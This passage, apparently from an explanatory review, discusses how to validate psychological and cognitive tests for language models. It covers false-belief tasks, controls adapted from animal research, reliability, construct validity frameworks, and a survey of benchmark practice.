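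In people, too, correlated test scores do not prove that the tests measure one general ability. If people had 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 50 of them chosen at random, two tests would share about 25, and their scores would correlate at about 25/50 = 0.50. That is close to the average correlation between human cognitive tests, although the example includes no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916, and psychologists still disagree about whether the general factor, *g*, reflects one underlying cause.

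Factor analysis can also miss a process that every subject has. Nearly everyone who takes a written test can see the page, so eyesight explains little of the variation in scores, even though people need it to take the test. If all the models in a sample tracked beliefs equally well, that capacity would produce no differences in their scores, and so no factor. Correlations across models can suggest where to look for a shared process, but confirming that one exists requires interventions on a single model, like those of Sahin and colleagues.

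## How a task could be validated afresh for language models

Altered stories, fair testing conditions, internal activity and correlations between tests can each provide part of the evidence about what a test measures in a language model. Researchers disagree about how to combine this evidence and whether to start with a test designed for people.

### The case against human tests

In *Position*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Tom Sühr and colleagues urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop new tests for AI. They compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but it wouldn't be a pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

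Psychologists choose a test's items and interpret its scores using data from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Sühr and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't belong to that population, so the items may relate to the trait differently in a model, or not at all. They call this population mismatch.

They also describe a construct mismatch, which could remain even if the items worked the same way statistically in models as in people. Psychologists identified traits such as extraversion by studying how people, with bodies and social lives, differ from one another. Models may differ from one another in other ways, and some human traits, such as anxiety, may mean nothing when applied to them.

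Sühr and colleagues add that many studies could hardly have produced a result unfavorable to the models. Suppose a researcher gives a model a personality questionnaire and reports that its average scores are similar to people's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The scoring reverses one of two opposing items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", so a model that gives both the highest rating would average 3 and appear similar to people.

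Sühr and colleagues discuss an opposing view from Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by letting researchers compare methods on equal terms. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models trained on the same data. But they say rankings are unstable when the training differs, as it does between people and models, so a model that beats people on one test may lose to them on a similar one.

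Population mismatch shows that nobody has validated a human test for models, but it doesn't rule out doing so. Sühr and colleagues would accept a human construct if there were substantial evidence that it applied to models. They disagree with researchers who adapt human tests mostly about where to begin.

### Controls from research on animals and infants

Other researchers would keep the human tests but examine them as sceptically as psychologists examine tests for animals. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, warn against both crediting a system with a capacity it lacks and overlooking one it has. Dogs, for example, did badly on a test of whether they could keep track of a hidden object. The experimenter moved a reward inside a container, hid the reward somewhere new and then showed the dog the empty container. Later research found that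 the container had distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Other tests suggest that dogs do know hidden objects still exist.

Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in models' mistakes with large numbers. A model reads a long number as a series of tokens, each containing one or more digits. Grouping the digits from right to left, as people do with commas, can greatly improve its arithmetic.

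*Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it can be to block every shortcut. In one experiment, chimpanzees learned to choose the item that matched one they had just seen, and were right more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular items rather than the general idea of matching. In another, researchers tested whether macaques could judge how many shapes were in a picture. They kept the total area of the shapes constant so that the monkeys couldn't use it as a cue, but this made the shapes smaller in pictures with more of them, which created a new cue. The researchers eventually used seven sets of pictures to block different ways of succeeding without judging number.

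Rane and colleagues took the same approach to GPT-4o's ability to make transitive inferences, such as concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o was always right in this simple case. It was right 97% of the time when a list gave seven animals in order of their real size, but 78% of the time when the list reversed that order. Another version, adapted from animal research, did not mention size. The model chose between two words at a time, learned from feedback which choice was correct, and then had to choose between words it had not seen together. It was right 40% of the time, about what guessing would give.

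Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. But in the version with feedback, it also had to work out that the words had a hidden order, and it may have failed at that step. Giving people the same instructions would help show how much of the difficulty came from that step.

Some of the advice in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) would have prevented such problems. Ivanova recommends testing people on the exact items given to models, rather than assuming that people would pass. The original version of Kosinski's false-belief study had no human participants. Ivanova also recommends using many different tests of a capacity, because success on 20 varied theory-of-mind tasks is harder to explain by shortcuts than success on one.

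Mitchell brings together advice from this research in six principles:

1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt your own hypotheses as well as other people's, and design controls for the alternatives.
3. Write new variations of the test items to see whether success generalises.
4. Be curious about how the subject produces its answers.
5. Consider whether a subject that fails might have the capacity anyway.
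6. Analyse errors, and take negative results seriously.

To illustrate how easily people see human qualities in nonhumans, Mitchell uses a photograph of a monkey that appears to be smiling, although the expression signals terror. Mitchell also complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss repetitions and extensions of earlier studies as "incremental". This discourages the kind of long exchange of experiments that tested the helper and hinderer findings in infants.

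These principles are good advice for designing an experiment, but they don't specify how much evidence a particular claim needs.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) proposes that the evidence required should depend on how ambitious the claim is. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers into categories may only need to show that it does so accurately and consistently. A claim that the model has a psychological trait needs evidence that the scores measure that trait. Using the model as a substitute for human participants also requires evidence that it reproduces human data, even when the wording changes. The most demanding claim, that a model helps explain how people think, requires evidence about the model's internal processes as well.

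Lin assesses claims about what a score means using the five kinds of evidence in the professional standards for psychological tests. The table applies them to a false-belief test.

| Kind of evidence | Question about a false-belief test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the stories include the various ways in which someone can come to have a false belief? |
| Response processes | Do the model's answers depend on what the character saw or heard? |
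| Internal structure | Do scores on different kinds of belief story go together? |
| Relations to other variables | Do the scores predict other behaviour that depends on understanding beliefs? |
| Consequences | What happens if people rely on the scores? |

Lin calls this a dual-validity framework because it adds the standards researchers use for claims about cause and effect. One study compared simulated Chinese and American participants by prompting a model in Chinese for one group and English for the other, so any difference between the groups could have come from the language rather than the culture.

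A test also has to give consistent results before its scores can mean much. The reliability of a test is the degree to which its scores are free of random error, and it limits how well the test can predict anything else:

observed correlation ≤ √reliability

If a test's reliability is 0.40, its correlation with another measure can't be expected to exceed √0.40 ≈ 0.63, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable. Tests of language models can give very inconsistent results. In one study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

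Researchers also disagree about what validity is. Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this requirement too demanding for language models, because the internal causes researchers have found are mostly those of fairly narrow behaviours.

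Freiesleben prefers an older idea from Cronbach and Meehl, the nomological network, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relationships with other constructs and with observable behaviour. Researchers might propose that reasoning is related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence, then design tests and check whether models' scores fit that pattern. Freiesleben would start with networks established for people, since readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense, whereas Sühr and colleagues would start with how models actually differ.

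Whichever starting point researchers choose, they need predictions that could easily turn out wrong. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose developers say it measures intelligence because its scores correlate with those of other intelligence benchmarks. If those benchmarks actually reflect how much computing power went into training, the correlation suggests that IntelliBench does too.

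### How developers justify benchmarks now

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how far current practice is from these proposals. They began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, screening by GPT-4o mini and a check by 29 expert reviewers reduced these to the 445 they analysed.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
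| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Such items can be unrepresentative. For example, students take the AIME mathematics exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

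Many of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgment. Bean and colleagues obtained two reviews for 46 of the articles, and agreement between the reviews, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. Their eight recommendations include defining the phenomenon precisely, testing skills such as following an answer format separately, and keeping some items private.

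### A procedure for false-belief stories

Researchers could combine these proposals into one procedure, beginning with a precise claim. "The model has theory of mind" is too vague to test. A better claim is that a named version of a model, when it can write out its reasoning, correctly predicts where a character will look for an object, whatever the character has seen or heard about it. They should also state the scope, such as short written stories in English. This claim is about the model's answers and the information they depend on, so it can be true even if the model doesn't use the same computation as people.

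They then list other ways a model might get the right answer, and write stories for which those ways give different answers. Suppose every story mentions a cupboard, a drawer and an oven. Maxi puts his chocolate in the cupboard, and his mother later moves it to the drawer. The question is where Maxi will look, except in the "mother" version.

- **Away:** Maxi is out during the move and hears nothing about it.
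- **Watching:** Maxi watches the move, goes out and comes back.
- **Asleep:** Maxi is in the kitchen during the move, but asleep.
- **Mother:** Maxi is out, and the question is where his mother will look.
- **True call:** Maxi is out, and his mother phones to say that the chocolate is in the drawer.
- **False call:** Maxi is out, and his mother phones to say that the chocolate is in the oven. He believes her.

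The table is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. It shows the answer that each route would give.

| Route | Away | Watching | Asleep | Mother | True call | False call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the original place | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Name the present place | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Name the original place if anyone was out during the move, otherwise the present one | Cupboard | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
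| Name the original place if the person did not see the move, otherwise the present one | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Name the present place if the person saw the move or had a call about it, otherwise the original one | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Name the place where the person believes the chocolate is | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Drawer | Drawer | Oven |

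Every row is different, so if a model consistently followed one of these routes, its answers would show which one. A model that guessed at random among the three places would get all six right once in 729 attempts on average.

Only the false call can help distinguish belief reasoning from the rule about seeing or having a call, because the two predict the same answer in every other version. Suppose a model following either one gives the answer listed for it in the table 90% of the time and each of the other two places 5% of the time. If the model answers "drawer" after the false call, the evidence favours the rule by 0.90/0.05 = 18 to 1.

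Researchers should also counterbalance the places, use both "thinks" and "goes to look", and include the usual questions about where the chocolate was at the start and where it is now. People should answer the same questions about the same stories under matching conditions.

The next step is to check whether the answers stay the same after changes that shouldn't affect them, such as different names or option labels. If they don't, there is little point in interpreting the scores. Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model like answers from 1,000 people, because this makes the results look more precise than they are. Researchers learn more by writing new scenarios than by running the same one again.

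Success would be more convincing if the model also did well on tasks with other plots, such as deciding what to tell someone who missed part of a conversation. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could check whether a signal that Maxi's belief is out of date disappears after the true call. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) requires interventions on internal activity only for claims that a model's processes resemble people's. Such interventions would still give researchers another way to distinguish the routes here.

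The researchers should also predict how models will behave outside the test. For example, models with high false-belief scores might write better emails to a colleague who missed a meeting, because they include the changes she won't know about. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, as *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out, so the false-belief score should improve on a prediction based on general ability alone. The paper also cites research in which high scores on widely used medical exam benchmarks did not predict how well models handled real clinical records.

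If a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually suspect the test before the claim, because benchmark design is less developed than psychological testing. Researchers should say in advance which results would make them give up the claim, so that blaming the test doesn't become an excuse.

### Objections and replies

No list of alternative routes is complete, because a critic could keep proposing new rules, as with the experiments on chimpanzees. For example, a model could answer all six versions correctly by naming any place that someone tells the character about, and otherwise following the rule about seeing. This model would answer incorrectly if Maxi knew that his mother was joking.

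A test can also contain shortcuts that its designers tried to exclude. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2012, asks what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer. The designers warned against items that could be solved through word associations, such as the one between "racecar" and "fast". By 2020, models were right more than 90% of the time. Ivanova recounts that simple associations were enough to solve more than 10% of the original items. Models even did better than chance when researchers removed the first half of the sentence.

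As Halina argued about research on animals, the mere possibility of another explanation does not cancel the evidence. But researchers should report which alternative explanations they have ruled out, so that critics can propose others and write stories to test them.

Another problem is that later models may train on the stories once they are published. Ivanova considered GPT-4's success on Kosinski's true-belief controls uninformative because researchers had already discussed the original study and Ullman's alterations at length, and outsiders could not check GPT-4's training data. How much this weakens the result depends on how likely GPT-4 was to have trained on the stories.

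Researchers can keep some stories private or use a program to generate new ones. A developer could still train a model on the program's output, but a large and varied set of stories is hard to memorise. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons learned to match items. With 24 items, the pigeons memorised the answers, but with larger sets of up to 768, they switched to a general rule. A model trained on enough stories might similarly learn to track beliefs, or it might learn some regularity in how the program writes stories. Testing the model on stories from another source would help distinguish the two.

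A task validated for one model may also not be valid for the next. Lin says that evidence of reliability expires with each new version, and developers sometimes update a model without announcing it. Researchers can repeat the tests fairly easily, since a model can be given many tasks with much less effort than the same people can. But they also have to reconsider the list of routes, because a more capable model may find new ones.

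Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can't easily calibrate a test on a sample of models because, as Kearns also noted, it is unclear what population the sample would represent. Researchers don't need such a population to make a claim about one named model. But to say that one model has more of a capacity than another, they still have to show that the test works the same way for both.

Tests made for AI would face these problems too. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that leaked items and training aimed at benchmarks would distort any conventional test unless its designers controlled for them. New tests would also need names and definitions for what they measure. Lin suggests that a name should by default describe the measured behaviour, such as "accuracy in predicting where characters will search". Under Lin's rule, a name that refers to a similar human capacity requires an argument that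 what the test measures in the model plays a similar role to that capacity, and the human name itself requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in humans and models.

Rane and colleagues would allow the term "functional theory of mind" for a model that behaves as if it had theory of mind when the mechanism is unknown. The term follows research on animals. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and biologists can call this "functional teaching" without deciding whether the adults represent what the pups know. But readers may overlook the word "functional" and expect the model to do everything a person with theory of mind can do. A purely descriptive name avoids this, though it gives readers little idea of what else the model can do until researchers find out what the score predicts.
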